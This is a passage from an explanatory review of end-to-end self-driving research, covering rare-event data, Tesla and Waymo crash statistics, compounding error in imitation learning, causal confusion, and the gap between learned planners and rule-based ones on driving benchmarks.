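The design of the network also affects whether data helps. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that planners were relying on irrelevant details in very fine-grained maps of their surroundings. They compressed the map from 10,000 cells to 375 before it reached the planner. The success rate in the CARLA simulator rose from 36% to 57%, while the open-loop error barely changed. Their final design, trained by imitation alone, succeeded on 72.7% of routes and improved strongly with more data. However, the training routes included extra copies of the rare scenarios, so the network didn't have to learn from them at anything near their natural frequency.

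### Adding the right examples

Most of these studies can't show how performance in rare situations changes as training data grows. Naumann and colleagues found that lane changes improved more slowly than lane keeping, but lane changes aren't rare. Waymo's training data included construction zones and emergency vehicles, and its researchers chose test scenarios for interest and variety, but they published no separate scores for rare situations. Li and colleagues did test on a hundred challenging scenarios, after adding many safety-critical events to their training set.

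Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They varied the number of training examples for two types of scenario that their network handled badly, while keeping the whole training set at two million. One type, which seems from its label to involve joining a highway from a side road, had 643 examples, or 0.03% of the total. Raising this to 2,569 cut the error on that type by about a quarter. Raising the other type from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut its error by a third. Cutting the average error by a quarter would take between four and five times as much driving of every kind, or roughly seven million extra demonstrations, according to the curve they fitted to all their data. The comparison is loose, because one type of scenario need not follow the overall curve, but seven million is several thousand times the 1,926 examples added for the first type, which leaves plenty of room for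 error.

Developers can partly solve the averaging problem by giving more weight to situations they know cause trouble, and a few thousand examples may be enough. But both situations Zheng and colleagues studied were uncommon versions of normal driving, and they measured the improvement in open loop. *OpenLongTail* (2026) provides some closed-loop evidence that synthetic training views made from ordinary videos can improve driving in long-tail events, though the benefit depended on how well the source videos matched the target situations.

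Rarity alone is a poor guide to which driving clips to add to the training data. *PAD* (2026) argues that a demonstration's rarity or difficulty doesn't show how much it will help a particular policy, because the policy may already handle that situation well. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), each planner improved most when trained on difficult scenes generated to exploit its own weaknesses.

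As training data grows, a network also seems to learn some things before others. Jeon and colleagues tested what their policies had learned by trying to read the future positions of nearby vehicles from the networks' internal activity. With more data, the policies got better at disregarding distant vehicles that didn't matter, but in near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle still appeared too late. When they corrected these internal predictions, the planned paths became safer, so the late predictions were at least part of the reason the original paths were less safe.

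### Tesla's fleet

Tesla's answer to rarity is to collect data from customers' cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued for this approach at the CVPR conference in June 2026. A driving network turns about two billion pieces of input, mostly thirty seconds of video from seven cameras, into two outputs, steering and acceleration. The network could learn countless misleading patterns from so much input, and he said that only fleet-scale data can rule them out. According to *特斯拉CVPR 2026 演讲全文和详解* (天天值得买, 2026), a Chinese account of the talk, about 1.3 million Teslas had the supervised self-driving software and had covered 10.8 billion miles with it. One of his examples was a child who fell off a bicycle into the road, which engineers would struggle to stage in every variation.

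There is a good case that a large fleet can collect enough examples of rare situations to learn from. Tesla's fleet has driven 10.8 billion miles, so it has probably met an event that happens once in ten million miles about a thousand times. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles of driving, which more likely than not would contain no example of such an event. If long-tail situations take up 0.03% of Tesla's miles, they still account for over three million miles. Tesla can also choose what to train on, so the averaging problem and the flattening curves for ordinary driving don't necessarily apply to it. If a few thousand examples of one situation help as much as they did for Zheng and colleagues, the company with the most cars can find them soonest. Drivers also mark many of the failures for free when they take over.

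Tesla still has to find the rare events in what its cars record. Seven cameras recording five million pixels 36 times a second produce more than a billion pixels every second, too much for the cars to send to Tesla, so each car needs a way to select what to keep. Saving data when the driver takes over is useful, but some takeovers happen because the driver wants to park, and a mistake that doesn't alarm anyone may go unrecorded. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which looks for moments when the software's choice differs from the human driver's, but they write that Tesla has published no details.

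A larger fleet also encounters more new situations. Collecting data works best for events that recur often enough to supply examples before they cause much harm. If thousands of different events each happen once in ten billion miles, 1.3 million cars will keep encountering events that are new to the whole fleet, and the network will have to generalise. More recordings of good driving may also not help much with mistakes that arise only when the network is in control. In several of the closed-loop studies, gains levelled off on these mistakes.

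Tesla's network learns from more than imitation of the two outputs. Elluswamy said that it also predicts the objects, lanes and occupied space around the car, and produces reasons in words. These tasks provide some of the denser training that Li and colleagues recommend. The fleet is probably an advantage for known situations that recur, but outsiders can judge whether it covers the rest of the tail only from how the cars perform.

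### 275 million miles without a death

Serious harm is rare enough that performance is hard to measure. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as people. Suppose that deaths happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of driving $m$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda m}$. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, a death-free run has to be so long that a fleet with that rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

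$$e^{-\lambda m} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

If a fleet drives N miles without a death, the statistical rule of three says with 95% confidence that its death rate is below about 3/N per mile. RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

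Strictly, the count starts again whenever the developer changes the software, since the new version might be worse. Companies update their software long before most fleets could drive 275 million miles. The same statistical rule applies to particular situations. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand closed lanes, a company would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry, and those closures would have to be representative of the ones its cars will meet.

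### Crash rates for Tesla and Waymo

Companies therefore tend to compare less severe crashes, which are more common. In his June talk, Elluswamy showed Tesla's own figures for the average distance between major collisions, which 天天值得买 reproduces:

| | Supervised self-driving | US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 8.9 million miles | 1.5 million miles | 5.9 |
| Other roads | 2.9 million miles | 505,000 miles | 5.7 |
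| All roads | 5.1 million miles | 699,000 miles | 7.3 |

The ratio for all roads is higher than the ratio for either kind of road. This can happen because the two groups drive on different mixes of roads. The figures imply that about 64% of the self-driving miles were on highways, where collisions are less frequent for everybody, compared with about 42% for the average American driver. With the same mix, the advantage would be just under sixfold.

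The remaining gap is large, and chance is unlikely to explain it, because 10.8 billion miles would include about 2,100 major collisions at a rate of one every 5.1 million miles. The cause is harder to identify. A human supervised throughout and presumably prevented some collisions. Owners choose when to switch the system on, and may drive themselves in heavy snow or confusing roadworks. Teslas are also newer than the average American car. Comparing self-driving Teslas with manually driven ones would remove much of the age difference, and Elluswamy reported that the self-driving cars went further between collisions in that comparison too. But this comparison wouldn't separate the software's contribution from the supervisor's.

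Waymo's reported crash reductions are cleaner evidence in this respect, because nobody was at the wheel. Remote staff can help a stuck car, but they don't sit ready to brake. The main question is which human drivers to compare the cars with. By Tesla's numbers, average Americans have about three times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it, so a robotaxi that works mostly in cities should be compared with people driving on similar streets. Deaths are also too rare to compare with much confidence. At the average human rate, there would be about one death in 100 million miles, so a fleet that had driven that far with none, or with two, would be very weak evidence of whether it was safer than human drivers.

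Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) tried to match the conditions more closely in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They compared 2,100 crashes of cars with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars. In most similar scenarios, accidents were less likely with automated driving, though in some conditions they were more frequent. Their data is now old for a field that changes this fast, and it leaves out trips without a crash.

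Even a fair comparison of overall crash rates would reveal little about the long tail. Suppose a car crashes ten times as often per mile in long-tail situations as elsewhere, and those situations make up 0.03% of its miles. Its overall crash rate is then only 0.27% higher than if it handled them as well as everything else. With 2,100 collisions, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 2%, which is much larger than that difference.

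## Why small errors grow when the model drives itself

Rare situations can't explain every failure. Even the best model that Naumann and colleagues trained drove off a nearly empty simulated highway after about a kilometre, with no unusual obstacles in the way. A more likely cause is that a policy in control of a car has to recover from its own small mistakes, and recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovery.

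### How a drift becomes a mistake

Suppose a policy steers slightly too far left, so the car ends up 10 centimetres from its usual line and the next camera image shows the road from there. Human drivers wander by that much too, so the training data probably includes similar views. But if the policy doesn't steer back, the gap grows to 30 centimetres and then to 60, and the training data has fewer examples of what to do. The policy's output becomes less reliable just when the car needs a correction, so the next error is likely to be larger. This is called compounding error, and it is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Here, the model's own actions cause that difference.

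In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to play the video game Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert program. Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get past one from close up. Training on more of the expert's play didn't help.

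The size of the problem depends on how long the policy has to drive. Let $T$ be the number of decisions in a drive, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert got into. Each decision costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive. For a policy $\pi$ that copies an expert $\pi^*$, Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper that

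$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In a 60-second drive with ten decisions a second, $T$ is 600. If the policy makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, and the extra cost can be as high as 600 × 600 × 0.0001, or 36.

That number rests on very pessimistic assumptions. The chance of any mistake during the minute is at most 600 × 0.0001, or 6%. The bound allows for a policy that gets every later decision wrong after its first mistake. It also allows for all the mistakes to fall on the first decision of the drive, because $\varepsilon$ is only an average. In that case, 6% of drives have 600 wrong decisions each, for an average of 36 per drive. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the minute, a drive that goes wrong has about half its decisions left, and the average is about 18. Either way, doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the average number of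 wrong decisions.

The outlook is much better for a policy that is equally accurate in the situations its own driving produces. Ross and colleagues show that if $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in those situations, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u$ equal to 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.06 instead of 36. If the expert needed about a second to recover, $u$ would be around 10 and the limit would be 0.6. For a ten-minute drive, the first formula gives 3,600 out of a possible 6,000, while the second gives 0.6 with $u$ equal to 1. But if one wrong action can have a result the expert can't correct, such as sending the car off a bridge, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the second formula is no better than the first.

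Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do reach the quadratic bound. Errors usually grow more slowly on ordinary roads, because a car that drifts a little can still steer back. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* describes a small behaviour-cloning policy, trained on about 3.3 hours of recordings, that drove alone on simulated roads for hours without a collision. It made 72,000 decisions an hour, so a rate of one mistake in 10,000 would have meant about seven mistakes an hour. It must have recovered from them or made far fewer. This is weak evidence, since the author watched these runs but didn't measure them, and the simulator gave the policy exact lane positions. Still, it suggests that the quadratic bound is a poor predictor on an easy road. Using the bound to make a prediction also requires a value for $\varepsilon$. A planned path never matches the recorded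 one exactly, so that value depends on how large a difference one chooses to count as a mistake.

### Learning the wrong cue

Some policies make large errors as soon as they take control, rather than drifting gradually. They have learned to rely on a cue that accompanies the right action in the recordings instead of on its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can reach a low training loss by learning to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. It would drive better with the dashboard covered, even though it would have less information.

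Ordinary error measurements don't reveal this, because the light and the braking also occur together in recordings not used in training. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in several Atari games by printing the player's previous move on the screen. In Pong, the network given this number predicted the expert's moves better than the network without it, but scored fewer points when it played.

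Giving a network more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues report an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained two networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V. One received the car's past positions and the other didn't. The network with past positions predicted held-out driving better, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. Its average number of collisions was also nearly double, although the counts varied widely.

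A network can learn to rely on the car's past motion because good driving is smooth. A car that has been slowing down for half a second will probably keep slowing down. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes how this can make a car drive past a stop sign. In most of the recorded frames near the sign, the driver has already begun to brake, so a network can learn to brake because the car is braking. When that network drives, it never starts braking, so the car goes past the sign. Bansal and colleagues hid the past positions in half of the training examples to force the network to use other information. Their final model stopped for signs in 20 simulated scenes and drove on when they removed the signs.

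### A stopped car stays stopped

A network that receives the car's past speed as an input can also learn to stay stopped. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while the car records ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the car is still stationary one frame later, so a network that never accelerates from zero speed is right 299 times. The driver is waiting because of the light, but the light takes up only a few pixels, while the speed is a single number and easier to learn from. If the network later stops for another reason, such as braking too hard for a bend, it can then remain stopped.

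Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, named this the inertia problem and found that more data could make it worse. They tested policies in the CARLA simulator, in an empty town and weather that were new to the policy. With 10 hours of training data, the policy completed 91% of trips and ran out of time on 4%. With 100 hours, it completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. In a separate count, the share of trips on which the car stood still for at least eight seconds before the time limit also rose with the amount of data.

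This result can't be generalised to all large datasets, because the training data came entirely from one simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road. The extra hours added a lot of waiting at lights and little variety. In that town, the policy completed 97% of trips after training on 10 hours of data and 96% after 100. Codevilla and colleagues also found that training the network to predict the car's speed from the image partly solved the problem, since the image layers then have to pick up visible signs of how fast the car should be going. In the new town and weather, this raised the completion rate from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

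Planners with more structure have the same weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested VAD, which, like UniAD, is built from connected modules. When VAD received a speed reading of zero while the car was moving, its average path error rose from 0.61 metres to 5.54, and its success rate in a closed-loop CARLA test fell from 17% to 3%. The paper's own planner has a separate branch that interprets the scene without information about the car's motion. With the same false reading, its error still rose from 0.47 metres to 4.08, and its success rate fell from 19% to 6%.

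Part of that damage is reasonable behaviour. A stationary car can't cover much ground in three seconds, so even an excellent planner should shorten its path if the speedometer reads zero. The comparison between straight driving and turns is easier to interpret. About three-quarters of the dataset is straight driving, where continuing the current motion is usually right. VAD's error was 0.62 metres on straight driving and 0.91 metres on turns, while the separated design's was 0.47 metres on straight driving and 0.63 metres on turns. Tang and colleagues seem to have weakened the shortcut without removing it.

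Researchers disagree about what to call these failures, because a misleading cue causes harm only when the policy's own driving changes the situation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups inertia with the "copycat problem", in which a policy repeats its previous action, and mentions that some earlier researchers attributed such failures entirely to distribution shift. It calls the failures, under either name, "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". Each version has needed its own fix so far, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

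### Failing at an ordinary turn

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Southeast University in China and the car maker Chery, tested driving models on an everyday manoeuvre, a turn of about 90 degrees at a junction. The team collected 269 such turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. They tested six released models and one they had trained themselves.

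A car fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, stalls, doesn't take the turn or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure. The models passed these shares of the turns:

| | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
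| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| The team's own model | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The six released models average 36%, and the best single result is 68%. Four of the six also have scores on NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans made from positions the human driver reached. Their plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of the turns in that test, under a stricter rule. These four also average 36% in closed loop, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different models. About half of the NAVSIM turns begin with the car already turning, so a policy that just continues the motion does well.

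The most common failure on turns was leaving the road. Only about a tenth of the failed turns were due to collisions with other vehicles that were the model's fault. Turns were much harder than straight driving for most of the models Gao and colleagues compared. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the team's own model passed between 33% and 56% of turns on Odyssey, but between 87% and 91% of straight stretches of similar length.

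Some of the low scores have other causes. UniAD completed only 54% of the straight stretches, so difficulty with turning can't fully explain its 9% on turns. On AlpaSim and Odyssey, Gao and colleagues had to synthesise UniAD's camera views from differently placed cameras, which left part of the rear view black. The developers of five models, including the team's own, had each trained their model or reported its results on one of the three simulators. On average, these models passed 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two, which suggests that the developers had partly tuned them to it.

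The human figures come from replaying the recorded drive, so they don't measure how well a person would drive in the simulators. On HUGSIM, every failure was a collision with traffic the simulator had added, which the replay couldn't react to. A person would probably have avoided most of these collisions. On Odyssey, the replay failed when a corner of the car crossed the edge of the mapped road by less than 80 centimetres. The replay's 100% on AlpaSim means little, because the simulator built its scenes from the same recordings.

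### A few degrees at the junction

Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting conditions to find out where the driving went wrong. Some starts were half a metre to one side, three degrees off in heading, or a metre per second too fast or too slow. For most of the models, 23% to 41% of the turns ended in a pass from some starts and a failure from others.

The cars mostly corrected these differences before they reached the junction. Ten metres before it, the errors in heading and speed had gone, but part of the sideways error remained. In pairs of one failing and one passing car on the same turn, the two looked much alike until they entered the junction. Five metres in, the failing car's heading was further from the human driver's in 82% of the pairs.

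To test whether heading errors cause failures, the team rotated the car by four degrees as it entered turns that a model normally passed. That made garage fail 3 of 17 turns, the team's own model 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Garage and the team's model failed only when the rotation pointed the car towards the inside of the turn, and WA-JEPA failed only when it pointed towards the outside. Moving the car sideways by five centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

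This doesn't show that position is unimportant, because five centimetres is a much smaller disturbance than four degrees. A car four degrees off course ends up about 70 centimetres to one side after ten metres. For UniAD and the team's own model, the sideways position at the entry did help separate failing starts from passing ones.

Gao and colleagues also tested a heading correction on turns that a model had failed. They rotated each new plan by the difference between the car's heading and the human driver's, typically 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. This rescued 36 of 71 failed turns: 7 of 10 for garage on AlpaSim, 9 of 19 for the team's own model there, and 20 of 42 for three models on Odyssey. Rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3 of the 71. A working car couldn't use this correction, because it has no human path to compare itself with, but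 the experiment shows that many of the failed plans needed only a small change in direction.

This looks like compounding error, but unlike in the worst case, errors don't grow without limit on straight roads because the models usually steer back. In a junction, they have only a few seconds to correct an error, and the right heading changes constantly. Gao and colleagues measured how often garage planned a path that left a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path. Inside junctions, this happened in 2% to 3% of frames when garage planned from the recorded positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself.

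The team also tested other explanations. Giving the turn command earlier, improving the route, planning more often and replacing simulated images with real ones made little difference. Excessive speed may explain some failures, because limiting the speed at the entry fixed 5 of 17 failed turns for the team's own model, while a change that should have had no effect fixed 1 of 20.

Misleading cues also played a part. WA-JEPA often drove straight on at junctions, and swapping its command from "left" to "right" at a T-junction moved the end of its planned path by less than one degree. In its training data, 78% of turns were already visible in the car's past motion, so the network could predict most turns without learning what the command meant. DrivoR used its command mainly at low speeds, probably because the drivers it learned from had already slowed down before turning. When Gao and colleagues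 re-ran 110 turns that DrivoR had missed and set its speed input to only 2 metres per second, it turned in 63 of them and passed 33.

These models are research systems, and the results don't measure how often a Tesla or a Waymo fails a turn. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places, so the rankings there are uncertain. But turns made up 5.2% of the NVIDIA driving dataset that Naumann and colleagues used, over a hundred times the share of long-tail situations in Waymo's dataset. A policy can have thousands of examples of a manoeuvre and still fail at it when it has to start from a position its own driving led to.

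### Practising recovery from a push

An obvious remedy is to add training examples that show a car in the wrong place and how to get back. Pomerleau did a simple version of this by shifting camera images sideways. Bansal and colleagues applied the idea to city driving after finding that about 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to 60 days of continuous driving, weren't enough for plain imitation. The car trained that way would get stuck behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street or hit it.

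Bansal and colleagues took recorded paths and, at the middle of each, moved the car by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. These altered examples counted one-tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve. Some of the altered paths hit other cars or left the road. They added penalties for both, so the network could learn from crashes that no real driver had been in.

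In 20 simulated scenarios, the car approached a bend from the wrong position and angle. The plain imitation model recovered in none of them. A model also trained on the altered paths recovered in half, those with lower starting speeds. Models also trained with the penalties and with less weight on imitation recovered in all 20. In another set of scenarios, the final model hit a parked car 10% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other versions. Bansal and colleagues also ran the final model on a real car, but wrote that it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

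ChauffeurNet took as input a drawing of the road from above, with other vehicles as boxes, so it wasn't end-to-end. The drawing made the method easy to apply, because moving a car in a drawing takes only a few lines of code. Moving it in camera footage requires a new image from a place where there was no camera.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

Artificial pushes rely on engineers to guess where the policy will go wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the policy find those situations itself. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", and works like this:

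1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that drives best.

The expert can also make some of the decisions in the early rounds, when the policy still reaches situations that a better one would avoid. After enough rounds, the training data covers the situations the policy's own driving produces. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the loss function, one of the policies then comes close to the $uT\varepsilon$ limit. The $\varepsilon$ in that guarantee is the lowest error a single policy can achieve on all the collected data, so DAgger can't make up for a network that is too simple for the task.

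"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space where a steering mistake can send the kart over the edge. With plain imitation, extra laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added about one lap of new data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

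The method is harder to use with real cars, because someone has to let an unreliable policy drive, and people aren't good at saying exactly how they would have steered when they weren't steering. Takeovers in Tesla's fleet are a partial substitute, because they show a person correcting a situation the software got into. But a heading error of a few degrees at a junction may not alarm the driver until it is too late for the takeover to show much about how to avoid the error.

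In a simulator, a program that knows the exact map can act as the expert. Gao and colleagues used this approach to adapt the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The original model isn't meant to turn at junctions. They left its vision layers unchanged and trained only 5% of its weights. In the first stage, the model learned from recorded drives and from versions of them with the car's position shifted. In the second, the model drove through AlpaSim scenes while the program worked out a path back to the lane from each position the car reached.

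The model passed 19% of AlpaSim turns before the first stage, 51% after it, and 76% after the second. None of the test scenes were used in training. The model's pass rate also rose in the other two simulators, where it had never trained, from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

DAgger explains only part of the improvement. More than half of the rise on AlpaSim came in the first stage, before the model had practised in the simulator. The second stage also added hand-written rules for speed, but removing them made no clear difference to the turns. Leaving out the examples of steering back from the model's own positions lowered the pass rate by 9 points on AlpaSim and by 14 and 15 points on the other two. The drop on AlpaSim is substantial, but it accounts for less than half of the 25 points the model gained there in the second stage.

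### Why more recovery data didn't help

The model still failed a quarter of the turns in AlpaSim and about half of those in the other simulators. Small errors inside junctions seemed to be the cause, so Gao and colleagues pushed the simulated car off its line there and trained the model on the drive back to it. They compared this model with a control, a copy trained for equally long without the new data. After a push, the new model completed 23 of 27 turns without incident, and the control completed 14. But on turns without a push, the new model did no better than the control in any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower.

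The new model had learned a shortcut for recovering, which was to steer towards the route it was given. This worked during training because the route ran accurately along the lane. On Odyssey, the route often lies several metres away from the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the original model had driven cleanly, the new model managed only 2, but it managed 11 when given an accurate route.

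The team then shifted the route at random during training so that the model couldn't rely on it. This weakened the shortcut, and two versions trained this way passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the models they started from. Most of this gain came from the extra training, as the team found when it trained the control for equally long. The team had this longer control for only one of the three training runs, so the new data may still have helped a little.

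Differences in the tests and starting models may explain why this result seems to conflict with ChauffeurNet, which recovered only after training on altered paths. Bansal and colleagues measured recovery by placing the car off its line, and by that measure recovery data also worked for Gao and colleagues. ChauffeurNet's baseline had never trained on altered paths, whereas the openpilot model had already learned from shifted positions and from its own mistakes. The null result is therefore evidence against adding more pushes to a model that has had this practice. It doesn't show that a policy trained only on good driving can do without them.

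## Is planning the bottleneck, or perception?

The most common failure in the LaWanle study was leaving the road at an ordinary junction, which looks more like bad planning than a failure to detect something. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, that the bottleneck has long been decision-making in long-tail situations rather than perception. If they are right, a system that perceived the scene correctly would still make bad decisions in those situations.

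Researchers can separate planning failures from perception failures by giving a planner the true positions of everything around the car. Any failures that remain are planning failures, and the rest were due to perception. The share of failures that better perception would prevent can overlap with the share that better planning would prevent, so the two needn't add up to 100%. If a car misjudges a cyclist's position by half a metre and also leaves too little room, fixing either fault might prevent the crash.

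### Simple rules and learned planners on nuPlan

The nuPlan dataset includes a simulator that suits this test. The simulator recreates 15-second scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving and gives the planner a detailed map and the position, direction and speed of surrounding objects. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared learned and rule-based planners on 1,118 of these scenes.

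The simplest rule-based planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000. It follows the centre of a lane and controls only the car's acceleration:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^2$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ is its target speed, $s$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead, $s^*$ is a safety margin and $a$ is the maximum acceleration. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. If $a$ is 1 metre per second squared and $\delta$ is 4, a car at half its target speed, with a gap of twice the safety margin, accelerates at 1 − 1/16 − 1/4, or about 0.69 metres per second squared. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term equals 1 and the car slows down.

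Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed, a stronger planner with no learned parts, on top of this rule. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each candidate for four seconds, assuming that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

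All the scores below are out of 100. In closed loop, a planner usually scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision.

| | Closed loop, reacting traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
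| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |

PDM-Closed beat the best learned planner by 20 points in closed loop, although both had equally good perception. The planners ranked in almost the opposite order in open loop. PDM-Open came first in open loop, although its only inputs were the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, which gave it no information about where other vehicles were. In closed loop, it extrapolated its own errors and sometimes drove off the road. IDM can lose open-loop points by choosing a different lane from the human driver.

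Learned planning can do harm even when the information is good. Dauner and colleagues let a small network adjust the path from PDM-Closed. When the network could change the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58. The score stayed at 92 when the network could change only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car's controller ignores, although the open-loop score doubled to 84.

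The size of PDM-Closed's lead is less certain than it looks, because the planner's scoring formula closely resembles the benchmark's. IDM doesn't have that advantage, but the simulator moves the other cars with a similar model. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by nuPlan's developers, warns that this may favour IDM unfairly. IDM led PlanCNN by five points in that simulated traffic and by three in replayed traffic, where the similarity can't help it. The safest conclusion is that learned planners from 2023 did no better than a simple rule from 2000 when both had excellent information.

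### Rare situations with accurate positions

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, so its score of 92 also suggests that nuPlan consists mostly of easy driving. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) made the scenes harder by adding cones, parked vehicles, crashed cars and pedestrians. The resulting benchmark, interPlan, has eight types of scene, with ten scenes of each type. The planners still received accurate object positions, and had trained only on ordinary nuPlan driving. A planner that got stuck behind an obstacle scored zero for that scene.

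PDM-Closed fell from 92 to 42, and the best learned planners, PDM-Open and DTPP, both scored 25. In construction zones, PDM-Closed and DTPP both scored 18, which probably means they got past the cones in about two in ten scenes. A version of IDM that can change lanes scored 21. At accident sites, every planner scored zero except DTPP, which scored 18.

These planners failed for different reasons. PDM-Closed received the positions of the cones but had no way to move into the next lane. PDM-Open received no information about the cones, so its failures are not evidence about planning with full information. DTPP is the fairest test of a learned planner here, because it takes other road users into account and can leave its lane. In the scenes that required a lane change, it avoided collisions 93% of the time but reached the correct lane only 33% of the time.

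Hallgarten and colleagues also had a language model choose a manoeuvre, such as merging left, and used PDM-Closed to carry it out. The construction score rose from 18 to between 27 and 52, depending on the language model. The simulator supplied the same information about the cones in both cases, so the improvement came from better decisions. The version that scored 52 did slightly worse than plain PDM-Closed across all eight types combined, mainly because it was bad at edging around parked vehicles.

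Newer learned planners have caught up somewhat. In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added people and vehicles to nuPlan scenes and used a language model to generate their behaviour, such as dashing across the road to catch a bus. Their benchmark, SemanticPlan, has over 230 scenes of more than 50 types. In the part that tests collision avoidance, planners received the usual map, route and tracked objects. PDM-Closed scored 0.644 out of 1, and a version with a learned addition scored 0.651. PLUTO, a learned planner from 2024, scored 0.616, while the others scored between 0.24 and 0.41. Gu and colleagues recorded the pedestrians' movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so a pedestrian couldn't step back from an approaching car, and some of the collisions may have been harder to avoid than real ones.

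In another part of SemanticPlan, the simulator also described people's actions in words, such as "waving to stop a car". Gu and colleagues added a language model to IDM to interpret these descriptions and choose actions like changing lanes or honking. This raised the overall score only from 0.353 to 0.389. A more cautious version, which could also decide to stop, entered far fewer forbidden areas but made so little progress that its score fell to 0.309. Even with these descriptions, the planner often didn't find a good response.

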